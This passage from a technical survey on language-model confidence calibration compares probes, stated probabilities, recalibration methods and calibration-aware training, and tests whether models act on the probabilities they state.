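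Comparing REL favours the probe, because it was fitted to known outcomes and the stated probabilities were not. Resolution is the fairer test. On TriviaQA, even perfect relabelling would raise the skill of the stated probabilities only from 0.04 to about 0.30, roughly half the probe's skill.

SimpleQA asks about obscure facts, and the model got only 7% of them right. The probe cut ECE from the stated probability's 0.661 to 0.075, almost entirely by giving low numbers to answers that are nearly all wrong. Like the stated probability, it can't pick out the few right answers. Its resolution is only 0.004 out of a possible 0.062, and a constant forecast of 7% would beat it.

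The probe transferred better to the other two tests. On EntityQuestions, its Brier score was 0.097, against 0.455 for the stated probability and 0.196 for a constant forecast. On NQ-open, a set of questions that people typed into Google, the three scores were 0.177, 0.416 and 0.246. The model also failed to give a readable probability for 28% of its NQ-open answers, whereas the probe scored them all. A probe trained on one set of factual questions can therefore work on others. On MATH-500, however, only its ranking carried over, so the overseer would have to recalibrate its probabilities for mathematics.

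Hidden states from the middle of the network worked best. Calibration and ranking were both good about 60 to 65% of the way through the layers, and performance on new tests declined towards the final layers.

A probe may also rely on superficial features of the question. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* tests probes that read the hidden state before the model writes anything and predict whether its samples will disagree. It compares them with a classifier that uses only which words the question contains. At the first layer where each probe became informative, it failed to beat the word classifier in 12 of 24 combinations of model and test, including 9 of the 11 factual ones. The probe at the best of the 21 layers beat the classifier in all 11 factual combinations, but choosing the best layer afterwards biases the comparison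 in the probe's favor. The comparison takes very little effort and is worth running for any new probe.

### Confidence in the question or in the answer

When Qwen3-14B gave both right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe separated them with an AUROC of only 0.650, no better than counting how often each answer appeared. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as a majority vote. Most of the probe's resolution comes from separating questions the model can answer from those it can't.

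*Calibration Is Not Enough* uses a simulation to show how well a method can score without using the answer. Each simulated question has a difficulty d drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each answer to it is right with probability 1 − d. A program that is given d and always outputs 1 − d has an ECE of about 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83. Its resolution is the variance of 1 − d, which is 1/12, or 0.083. These scores would look excellent for a real model, but if a model answered "1998" in one run and "1989" in the next, the program would give both answers the same probability.

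To detect this problem, the researchers sampled ten answers per question and grouped them by meaning. Their sensitivity score compares the confidence gaps between the largest and the smallest group with the gaps inside the largest group. A score of zero means that confidence doesn't respond to a change of meaning. They tested ten methods on 11 models, most of them with 7 to 123 billion parameters, and these are average results for six of the methods on SciQ and PopQA, a test that includes many obscure facts:

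| Method | ECE, SciQ | AUROC, SciQ | Sensitivity, SciQ | ECE, PopQA | AUROC, PopQA | Sensitivity, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| Likelihood of the answer | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| P(True) | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Score from attention patterns | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
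| Probe that reads only the question | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Probe that reads the answer | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.10 |

No method was best on every measure. The score from attention patterns (the weights that control how much each token draws on earlier ones) had the lowest ECE on both tests but was little better than chance at ranking on SciQ. The probe that reads only the question has zero sensitivity by design, and stated probabilities weren't much more sensitive.

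Low sensitivity is a good reason not to use a method to compare answers, but a high score isn't enough to recommend one, because the measure ignores whether confidence moved in the right direction. In the simulation, a program that gave 0 or 1 at random, according to difficulty, scored 0.18, the same as P(True) on SciQ.

The researchers also measured how much confidence changed when they reworded the instructions or when the model worded the same answer differently. All ten methods scored at least 0.89 out of 1 for consistency on these two data sets. Stated probabilities scored 0.98 or more, but high consistency is easy for a method that gives "95%" to almost everything, since always giving the same number would score 1.

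Low sensitivity to the answer matters only for some uses. An overseer deciding which questions to send to reviewers can use a signal that only reflects how hard each question is. But someone choosing between two versions of a program, or checking whether an agent's final answer differs from a safer one, needs a signal that changes with the answer.

### Forecasts of real events

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, asked six Claude and Qwen models about 3,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, where people bet on events. The models saw only the question, with no news or market prices. On events that resolved after June 2025, the four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, compared with 0.216 for a constant forecast of the base rate, so their skill scores were only 0.11 to 0.15. The smaller Qwen model, with 7 billion parameters, did worse than the constant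 forecast.

Murphy's decomposition for Claude Opus shows why a raw comparison between periods would mislead:

| Events resolved | REL | RES | UNC | Brier | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2024 | 0.023 | 0.048 | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.11 |
| After June 2025 | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.215 | 0.193 | 0.10 |

The Brier score is better by 0.014 on the later events, even though the model is much less likely to have seen their outcomes in training. But the later questions had more lopsided outcomes, which lowered UNC by 0.018, more than the whole improvement. Skill hardly changed. Resolution fell by almost a third, as expected if the model remembered some of the earlier outcomes, and calibration error halved. The intervals for the two periods overlap for both resolution and calibration error, so neither change is certain.

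Newer Claude versions didn't forecast better than older ones. This is surprising for Sonnet 4.6, because about 480 of its 1,152 later questions had resolved before its training data ended. The Claude models also tended to make large errors on the same events. Their squared errors had an average correlation of 0.75 on the later questions, compared with 0.53 between Claude and Qwen models. Part of this correlation arises because cautious forecasts all do badly on the same surprising outcomes. Because the errors are correlated, averaging several Claude models would remove less error than averaging independent forecasters.

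A market price is a harder reference to beat than the base rate. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, define a forecaster's edge as the market's Brier score minus the forecaster's on the same questions. UNC is the same for both and cancels out, which leaves

edge = (RES of forecaster − RES of market) + (REL of market − REL of forecaster).

Simulated agents illustrate the formula. They are named after real models, but the results don't measure those models. One agent beats the market by 0.005 because its resolution is higher (0.065 against 0.058), even though its calibration is slightly worse. Another has almost the same resolution as the market and gains 0.003 through better calibration.

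Edges this small take thousands of questions to confirm. If a forecaster typically differs from the market by 15 percentage points and about half of the events happen, an evaluator needs about 0.139/a² resolved questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true edge of size a. That is 348 questions for an edge of 0.02, 1,392 for 0.01 and 5,567 for 0.005. Even an edge of 0.02 is hard to reach, because a forecaster who differs from the market by 15 points and has exactly the right probability every time gains only 0.15² = 0.0225 per question.

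Live tournaments test complete systems, whose builders can add web search and combine several forecasts. The gap between AI and skilled people in these tournaments has almost closed. In July 2026, the ForecastBench team reported that AI models had likely reached parity with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The bots lost by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), though that doesn't prove the two teams were equally good.

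The result applies only to a selected team, since a team of all 274 bots lost by 12.08 points per question. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot. A single forecast from one model may therefore be less accurate than the winning team's. We also can't tell from a head-to-head score whether the remaining gap comes from calibration or resolution.

### The methods side by side

Resolution should matter most when choosing a method, because the probabilities can be recalibrated later. Someone with an open-weight model and a few thousand graded answers should try a probe first. For someone with only text access, a good starting point is the mix of agreement and stated probability that Del and colleagues tested, which needs just two runs. A stated probability alone takes the least compute, but it ranks at or near the bottom for resolution in most of the evidence here.

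Where the table gives two figures for ECE or AUROC, they are for SciQ and PopQA. A † marks evidence from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for frontier models. This matters most for sampling, because stronger models tend to repeat the errors they still make across samples.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Calibration error before recalibration | Resolution | Characteristic failure |
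|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | Text | A few tokens | High: ECE 0.15 and 0.61 | Low to moderate: AUROC 0.64 and 0.66 | Gives the same few high values to right and wrong answers |
| Hedging words | Text | A call to a judge model | Uneven: best of three methods across 80 models, but ECE 0.49 in free text† | Best of three methods across 80 models | Too vague for high thresholds, and readers disagree |
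| Option-letter probability | Token probabilities | Almost none | Moderate: ECE 0.11† | Best of four methods on multiple choice† | Close to 1 after a chain of thought |
| Likelihood of a free-text answer | Token probabilities | Almost none | Uneven: ECE 0.08 and 0.39 | Moderate to good: AUROC 0.68 and 0.84 | Depends on wording and on the prompt |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One short request | Moderate to high: ECE 0.15 and 0.33 | Good: AUROC 0.73 and 0.80 | Close to 1 in some reasoning models† |
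| Sampling consistency | Text | Many full answers | Often high on hard questions | Best of three signals on 842 questions: RES 0.064† | Full confidence in errors that the model repeats |
| Agreement mixed with stated probability | Text | Two full answers | Not a probability until recalibrated | Good: AUROC 0.75 to 0.84† | Misses errors that are both repeated and confident |
| Hidden-state probe | Model weights and graded answers | Almost none after training | Low on factual questions: ECE 0.01 to 0.08† | From high (RES 0.116) to almost none (0.004)† | Judges the question more than the answer, and needs recalibration for new kinds of task |

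## Correcting miscalibrated probabilities

An overseer who has graded a few hundred of a model's answers can use the grades to correct the model's probabilities for the next few thousand. Recalibration leaves the model unchanged and applies a function that converts each raw score into a new probability. An overseer who can train the model can instead train it to state better-calibrated probabilities. Both approaches work well on questions similar to the graded ones but much less reliably on others.

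### Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling takes the log-odds of the raw score s, multiplies them by a number a, adds a number b, and converts the result back into a probability:

p = σ(a × ln(s/(1 − s)) + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

A program chooses the a and b that give the best logarithmic score on the graded answers. Temperature scaling is the special case with b = 0 and a = 1/T, which leaves only one number to fit. The calculation is the same as for sampling temperature, applied to the two outcomes "right" and "wrong". At T = 2, 95% becomes 81%. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found temperature scaling surprisingly effective on most of their image and document classification tasks. But it leaves 50% unchanged and can't move other probabilities across 50%, so it can't turn 80% into 40%. *Uncertainty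 in Machine Learning* (2026) also mentions choosing T to minimize ECE, but a proper score is safer because ECE depends on how the answers are binned.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of being right. It uses the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which CORP also uses, to fit a step function to the graded answers, then uses that function to turn the scores of new answers into probabilities. The raw score doesn't have to be a probability, so the method also works for the mix of agreement and stated confidence.

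More flexible functions need more data, because chance distorts the observed frequency in every group they estimate. With ten groups whose true frequencies are all 80%, this error adds about 0.008 to the expected Brier score on new answers if the function is fitted on 200 graded answers, and 0.0008 if it is fitted on 2,000. Isotonic regression often needs less data than this suggests, because it merges similar groups. Ma and colleagues found that 50 graded mathematics answers were often enough, though the number depended on the difficulty of the problems. Temperature scaling can help with as few as 16 graded answers.

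### Recalibrating methods A and B

For the invented record of 1,000 answers, isotonic regression replaces each value with the share of answers at that value that were correct. Method A's 0.95 becomes 0.75 and its 0.80 becomes 0.50. Method B's 1.00 becomes 0.90, its 0.60 stays the same, and its 0.40 becomes 0.35.

| Method | REL | RES | UNC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, original | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.210 | 0.250 |
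| A, recalibrated | 0 | 0.010 | 0.210 | 0.200 |
| B, original | 0.0055 | 0.0475 | 0.210 | 0.168 |
| B, recalibrated | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.210 | 0.1625 |

A one-to-one function leaves resolution unchanged because it changes the values but keeps the groups. A function that merges groups can lower resolution. For example, giving B's two lower groups the same value, 0.50, would reduce RES from 0.0475 to 0.040. No function of the score alone can raise resolution, because answers with the same raw score always get the same new probability.

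Recalibration still changes decisions. If a review costs $5 and an error costs $100, the threshold rule is to release any answer with at least 95% confidence. Using A's original values, the overseer would release 800 answers, a quarter of them wrong, at an average cost of $21 across all answers in the record. Using B's, the average would be $7.50. After recalibration, neither method gives any answer a confidence of 95% or more, so the overseer reviews everything at $5 per answer. This avoids the costly releases, but reducing the number of reviews would require a method with more resolution.

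Platt scaling reaches the same values for A, with a = 0.705 and b = −0.977. Temperature scaling comes close, with a best T of about 2.9, which gives 0.74 and 0.62 and a Brier score of 0.203. Method B is harder for both because the log-odds of 1.00 are infinite, so the program has to lower that value slightly first. If it lowers it to 0.999999, Platt scaling gives about 0.90, 0.51 and 0.48, and the Brier score stays at 0.168. Lowering it to 0.99 instead reduces the score to 0.165. Isotonic regression is therefore the better choice for models that often state 100%.

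The recalibrated scores would be slightly worse on new answers. With 1,000 graded answers, A's score would average 0.2004. With 50 graded answers in the same proportions, it would average about 0.209, which is still much better than 0.250.

### Do corrections transfer to new topics?

Guo and colleagues assume that the graded answers and the new ones come from the same distribution. Xi and colleagues tested what happens when they don't, by fitting an isotonic function to Qwen3-14B's stated probabilities on TriviaQA and applying it to three other factual tests. The function cut ECE from 0.178 to 0.013 on TriviaQA, but only from 0.542 to 0.274 on the other tests. The model got 73% of the TriviaQA questions right but only about 26% of the others, so the function fitted to TriviaQA gave probabilities that were too high on the other tests. The adjusted probabilities had a Brier score of 0.236 on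 those tests, which is worse than the score of about 0.17 from always forecasting the model's accuracy on each test.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, ran a much larger test with models acting as judges, which state the probability that another model's answer is correct. Their main experiment covered eight small judges and eight domains, including mathematics, code and summarization. They fitted each correction on 24 answers from one domain and tested it on 24 answers from another, 448 times in all:

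| Correction | Data for fitting | Average change in Brier score | Transfers with a worse score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | One other domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt | One other domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic | One other domain | −0.078 | 33% |
| Temperature | The seven other domains together | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature | 16 answers from the new domain | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt | 16 answers from the new domain | −0.136 | 12% |

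A correction fitted to sixteen answers from the target domain beat every correction fitted on other domains, although its lead over pooled temperature scaling was small. The best correction lowered the average Brier score from 0.414 to about 0.243, but assigning 50% to every answer would have scored 0.25. Most of the improvement may therefore come from moving overconfident probabilities towards 50%. This would also explain why temperature scaling transferred best, since Platt scaling and isotonic regression also carry over the old domain's base rate.

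Borrowed corrections did worse on judges that were better to begin with. For four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, borrowed Platt scaling worsened the Brier score in 55% of transfers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it worsened the average score by 0.052, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 answers from the new domain improved it by 0.052. This is only one frontier judge, but a correction for large errors can damage probabilities that were nearly right.

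Similar accuracy in two domains does not show that a correction is safe to reuse. Afrin and Shihab found only a weak correlation between the accuracy gap and the change in Brier score (0.25, with an interval that includes zero). The correlation was 0.09 on answers from a second model. They also give a counterexample, in which a judge assigns a probability of 25% to half the answers and 75% to the other half, and is perfectly calibrated in the first domain. In the second domain, the answers given 25% are right 75% of the time, and those given 75% are right 25% of the time. Accuracy is 50% in both domains, but every probability in the second is off by 50 points.

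Unlabelled answers from a new domain aren't enough to correct a model's probabilities there. If two domains look identical without labels, but the model's answers are right 25% of the time in one and 75% in the other, any single probability will be off by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

A correction fitted with one prompt may also not work with another. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) used equivalent prompts to ask for confidence in the same fixed answers. Confidence changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, enough to move 4 to 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8. Ma and colleagues found that transfer between data sets is often asymmetric, so a correction function that works when moved from one data set to another may fail in the opposite direction.

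### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning models gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so stating 100% every time costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score of the stated confidence q. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected reward is

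p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)².

If an answer has probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is q = p. This gives an average reward of p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With the Brier term alone, it could get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence. With the logarithmic score in place of the Brier term, a deliberately wrong answer could still score higher than an honest one, even with the reward for correctness. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence would score 0.

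Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs. The model trained with RLCR had an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for ordinary reinforcement learning, and almost the same accuracy (62.1% against 63.0%). But its Brier score was 0.21, and a constant forecast would have scored 0.235, so its skill was only about 0.1. On six other data sets, its average ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.40 for the model before training. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration error often remains high outside the training domain, and that the model may still give high confidence to several contradictory answers.

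Miscalibrated probabilities are hard to correct with reinforcement learning because models start out giving only a few high values. Wang and colleagues show that the training signal for each value is proportional to how often the model outputs it. If a model outputs "95%" in 99% of its replies, training can barely move it towards other values. When they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC didn't rise.

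Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a round of training on examples before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses per question and give each one the target

target = ½ × share of the 50 that are right + ½ × (1 if this response is right, 0 if not).

If 30 of the 50 responses are right, the right ones get a target confidence of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3, which keeps the average target at 0.6, the fraction of responses that are right. The training set has the same number of examples for each target value, so that the model also practises stating low confidence. The model learns confidence from all the examples but reasoning only from the correct ones.

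With this preparation, RLCR's average ECE on eight general question sets fell from 0.312 to 0.182 and its AUROC rose slightly, from 0.694 to 0.713, although training used only mathematics. CalibSFT without the reinforcement learning cut ECE on those sets from 0.469 to 0.255, but its stated probabilities became worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, with AUROC falling from 0.657 to 0.612.

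### Training on the confidence token

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, apply a Brier loss directly to the model's probabilities for the confidence tokens 0 to 100. If the model gives token i a probability of πᵢ, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

Σ πᵢ (y − i/100)².

Suppose the answer is wrong, and the model would write "90" with probability 0.6 and "50" with probability 0.4. The loss is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.586, and training shifts probability towards lower numbers. Over many answers, the expected loss is lowest when the model always writes the number closest to its true chance of being right.

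This method needs only one graded answer per question, and 2,000 examples were enough. For Llama-3.1-8B, ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.480 to 0.041. On four other data sets, average ECE fell from 0.226 to 0.125 and AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.66. The gain was smaller for Qwen2.5-7B, whose ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.631 to 0.421. The method can also help with models that an overseer can't train. A Llama model trained to rate GPT-4o's answers had an average ECE of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence.

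### Agreement and probe scores as targets

A model can also be trained to state in one reply a probability that would otherwise take many samples to estimate. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, measured how often GPT-4.1-mini's sampled answers agreed on each training question. They replaced each level of agreement with the observed accuracy at that level, added a little noise, and trained the model to state the result. On new questions from GSM8K, ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04. When they trained on raw agreement instead, ECE was 0.37, because agreement overstated accuracy and the model learned to do the same.

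Outside the training domains, ECE improved from 0.33 to 0.20 on legal questions and from 0.23 to 0.18 on medical ones, but worsened from 0.10 to 0.18 on TruthfulQA. Ranking improved on all three. Training the model to state its confidence didn't help it choose which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. Training on both tasks together gave better calibration on all three domains than training on stated confidence alone, although calibration on TruthfulQA was still worse than before training.

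Xi and colleagues use a hidden-state probe as the teacher because it was much better calibrated than the model's stated confidence on factual questions. In their method, probe-guided self-distillation, the model answers each TriviaQA training question 20 times, and the probe scores every response. A program replaces the confidence numbers in the text with the probe's score, and a second model rejects responses whose tone doesn't fit the new number. Xi and colleagues then train the base version of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining responses. The trained model states its confidence in text, so using it doesn't require access to its hidden states.

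These are the results for Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA and, on average, on the three other factual tests:

| Training | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, other tests | AUROC, other tests | Brier, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 | 0.468 |
| Agreement as target | 0.063 | 0.236 | 0.753 | 0.222 |
| Accuracy over the samples as target | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 | 0.220 |
| ConfTuner | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.815 | 0.136 |
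| Probe score as target | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 | 0.147 |

The probe targets gave the lowest ECE on both, and giving every response to a question the same average score lowered ECE further outside TriviaQA, to 0.099. But ConfTuner had better ranking and a better Brier score on the other tests, so it may be the better choice for an overseer who can recalibrate, though Xi and colleagues ran it only once. When a ConfTuner reply gave a confidence number both in the reasoning and at the end, the two differed by more than 20 points in 28% of cases, compared with 0.1% for the probe-trained model.

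Even the two best methods have limited skill in new domains. Their Brier scores of 0.136 and 0.147 are modestly better than the score of about 0.17 from giving every answer in each of the three tests the same probability, equal to the model's accuracy on that test.

### What a model learns about its own errors

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, studied what such training teaches. They trained ten small open models to predict, before answering, how likely they were to correctly answer a multiple-choice question about science, medicine or arithmetic. The models answered without a chain of thought, so two quantities could be calculated exactly from the option probabilities. Accuracy is the probability of the correct option. Output consistency measures how concentrated the probabilities are, whichever option is correct. It uses the same normalized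 entropy score as for repeated samples, 1 − H/ln m, with m as the number of options.

Consistency and accuracy can differ greatly. If a model gives one of four options 97% and the others 1% each, its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is correct and 0.01 if it isn't.

The training succeeded by the usual measures. On topics left out of training, the correlation between the trained models' confidence and their accuracy was 0.73, compared with 0.04 for the untrained models' stated confidence. But on the science and medical questions, learned confidence followed consistency more closely than accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, the correlations were 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model had high confidence on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option.

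Arithmetic gave the opposite result, with confidence correlating more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The arithmetic topics left out of training were very similar to those in it, so the model could learn which kinds of problem it usually got wrong. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, confidence again followed consistency. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence matched consistency rather than accuracy.

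The study is limited to small models and to questions answered without reasoning. Xi and colleagues' results also suggest that a model can learn more than agreement, because their probe targets worked better than agreement targets outside the training domain. But their method also fails when a model repeats the same wrong answer. When Qwen3-14B chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question in all four orders of the options, the probe still gave that answer an average confidence of 0.67, and the other confidence measures were between 0.65 and 0.89.

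Recalibration and training are unlikely to find confident errors in a new domain. Recalibration correctly lowers method B's 500 answers at 1.00 to 0.90, but it can't show which 50 are wrong. If 25% of such answers are wrong on a new topic, 0.90 is still too high, and the model's output may not reveal this. Meyer and colleagues found that three extra samples all supported the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of another's eight. Finding these errors requires information from outside the model, such as graded answers on the new topic, a search for the cited source, or a test that runs the code.

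### Testing a correction on held-out domains

A random split of questions puts the same topics in both the fitting and test data, which makes a correction look better than it will be on new topics. The overseer should hold out whole domains, fit the correction on the others, and repeat until each domain has been held out once. The arithmetic result shows that it isn't enough for domains to have different labels, so the held-out domains should differ from the fitting data as much as real use will.

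For each held-out domain, the overseer can compare the corrected Brier score with the uncorrected score, the score of a constant forecast, and the score after temperature scaling on a few graded answers from that domain. The answers used for fitting must be separate from those used for testing. Afrin and Shihab found that letting the two overlap would have raised their correlation from 0.25 to 0.44. An average over domains can hide serious failures, so the results should also include the score for the worst domain and the share of domains in which the correction worsened the score.

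Confident errors need a separate check. Suppose the correction assigns unanimous answers a 90% probability of being correct. The overseer grades 100 unanimous answers from the held-out domain. If that probability is accurate, about 84 to 96 of them should be correct. If only 75 are, the correction is unsafe for that domain, even if its overall ECE is low.

Passing these tests doesn't guarantee that a correction will work in the next domain. Afrin and Shihab derived a formal test that rejects a correction borrowed from another domain only when its calibration error must exceed a chosen limit. Even with 1,024 graded answers from each domain, the test rejected only 13% of the corrections whose error exceeded the limit. If only a limited number of answers can be graded, it is better to use them to refit the correction for the new domain.

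## Testing whether the model acts on the probability it states

Calibration measures how well stated probabilities match outcomes, but decision analysts also check whether they match choices, as in the bets at the end of the SRI interview. An expert who says 90% but turns down a bet that would be attractive at 60% probably hasn't reported what they think. The same check works on a language model, and an overseer can run it before the outcome is known. It matters most for agents. If an agent says a script has a 60% chance of being safe but runs it regardless of the stakes, an overseer can't use the stated probability to predict the agent's behaviour.

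### A proper score adds up many decisions

A proper score and a set of decisions measure the same thing. Suppose an overseer releases an answer when its confidence p is at least τ. A wrong answer that goes out costs τ, and a right answer held back costs 1 − τ, which makes τ the break-even confidence. A right answer then incurs a cost at every threshold above p, and a wrong answer at every threshold up to p. Over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the costs add up to

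right answer: ∫ (1 − τ) dτ from p to 1 = (1 − p)²/2
wrong answer: ∫ τ dτ from 0 to p = p²/2.

The Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the stated probabilities, is twice the average loss from the decisions when thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) shows that other proper scores are also mixtures of losses from threshold decisions, with different weights. The logarithmic score weights each threshold by 1/(τ(1 − τ)), so a threshold of 0.99 counts about 25 times as much as one of 0.5.

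Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend plotting the average cost at each threshold, in what they call a Murphy diagram. If one method has the lower cost at every threshold, it is better under every proper score. Neither method in the invented record of 1,000 answers passes that test:

| Threshold τ | Cost, method A | Cost, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.150 | 0.120 |
| 0.70 | 0.210 | 0.110 |
| 0.90 | 0.190 | 0.070 |
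| 0.99 | 0.007 | 0.052 |

Method B has a lower loss at most thresholds. Above 0.95, however, method A releases no answers, while B still releases the 500 answers it gave a probability of 1.00, 50 of which are wrong. This has little effect on the Brier score because few of its thresholds lie in that range.

### Reading a belief off the switch point

If one probability drives a model's decisions, the model will act at every threshold below that probability and decline at every threshold above it. The prompt can state penalties instead of a threshold. A penalty of 7 for a false positive and 3 for a false negative implies a threshold of 7/(7 + 3) = 0.7. If a model acts at thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6 and declines from 0.7 to 0.9, its decisions imply a probability between 0.6 and 0.7. If it acts at 0.3, declines at 0.4 and acts again at 0.5, no single probability explains its choices.

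Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) used nine such thresholds in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave each model a table of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and a known outcome, then a new case. The true probability depended only on how many features were present, so they knew it exactly. They asked for the probability and each of the nine decisions in separate prompts.

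Total regret, the extra expected loss from a bad decision, is the sum of two parts. Belief loss is the extra expected loss from the action that the stated probability implies, compared with the best action. The optimization residual is the extra expected loss from the action the model took, compared with the implied one. For example, suppose an event has a true probability of 0.60, acting loses 7 if the event doesn't happen, and holding loses 3 if it does. The expected loss is 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 for acting and 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 for holding, so holding is better by 1.0.

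| Stated probability | Implied action | Action taken | Belief loss | Residual | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | act | act | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.65 | hold | act | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.75 | act | hold | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |

In the last row, the model's action is better than its stated probability, which can happen if the model uses a different belief when it decides.

These are the results with five features. Sun and colleagues divided each regret by the largest regret possible under the same costs. The second column gives the share of cases in which the nine decisions fit a single switch point. Random choices would fit one about 2% of the time.

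| Model and reasoning setting | Single switch point | Belief loss | Residual | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium | 100% | 0.017 | 0.005 | 0.021 |
| GPT-5.5, none | 84% | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.034 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 96% | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.022 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high | 98% | 0.026 | −0.010 | 0.016 |
| Llama 4 Scout, thinking | 56% | 0.039 | 0.010 | 0.049 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, none | 45% | 0.031 | 0.061 | 0.093 |

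Turning off reasoning barely changed GPT-5.5's belief loss but roughly quadrupled its residual, which means the model estimated the probability about as well as before but used it worse. Even when Sun and colleagues supplied the probability, GPT-5.5 without reasoning chose the action that probability implied only 87 to 90% of the time. The belief losses may be somewhat too high, because Sun and colleagues didn't tell the model in the prompt that only the number of features mattered. When they instead treated the observed frequency among exactly matching cases as the true probability, average total regret fell by 25%.

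Training a model to state better probabilities doesn't ensure better decisions. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to estimate the chance of severe hail. Belief loss fell by 0.125, but total regret fell by only 0.024 when the model made the decision in a separate conversation. When its stated probability stayed in the conversation, total regret fell by 0.111. Rewarding the decisions instead cut total regret by 0.184 in separate conversations but belief loss by only 0.020, so the model's decisions improved much more than its stated probabilities. For a yes-or-no decision with known costs, ordinary code can apply the threshold to the stated probability. The decision then always follows that probability, so the residual is zero and any improvement in the stated probabilities carries over in full.

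### When the stakes change the belief

The probability of an event shouldn't depend on what an error would cost. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this holds for six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, whose names give sizes of 2 to 12 billion parameters. In one case, the model reads about a 27-year-old student who has passed none of nine courses, and states the probability that the student drops out. A second prompt repeats the facts and adds that unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so support is worthwhile if the probability of dropping out is above 9.1%. The model then states a probability again and chooses whether to provide support. The test covered 200 cases from 20 data sets, with five pairs of costs and eight ways of describing them, including insurance and betting.

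When the models answered directly, adding the payoffs moved their stated probabilities by 16 to 24 points beyond sampling noise, and between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability in the same reply. Chain of thought reduced these contradictions to 5–8% in three of the larger models, but it didn't generally stop the probabilities from moving.

Fine-tuning reduced both errors. Each training example paired the model's own original probability with the action it implied, which taught consistency without giving information about the true outcomes. The excess shift fell to between 2 and 12 points for models trained to answer directly. The improvement in decisions carried over well to new subjects but poorly to new kinds of payoff, where 16 to 43% of decisions still contradicted the stated probability. The probabilities themselves stayed stable under new kinds of payoff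 but shifted more on new subjects.

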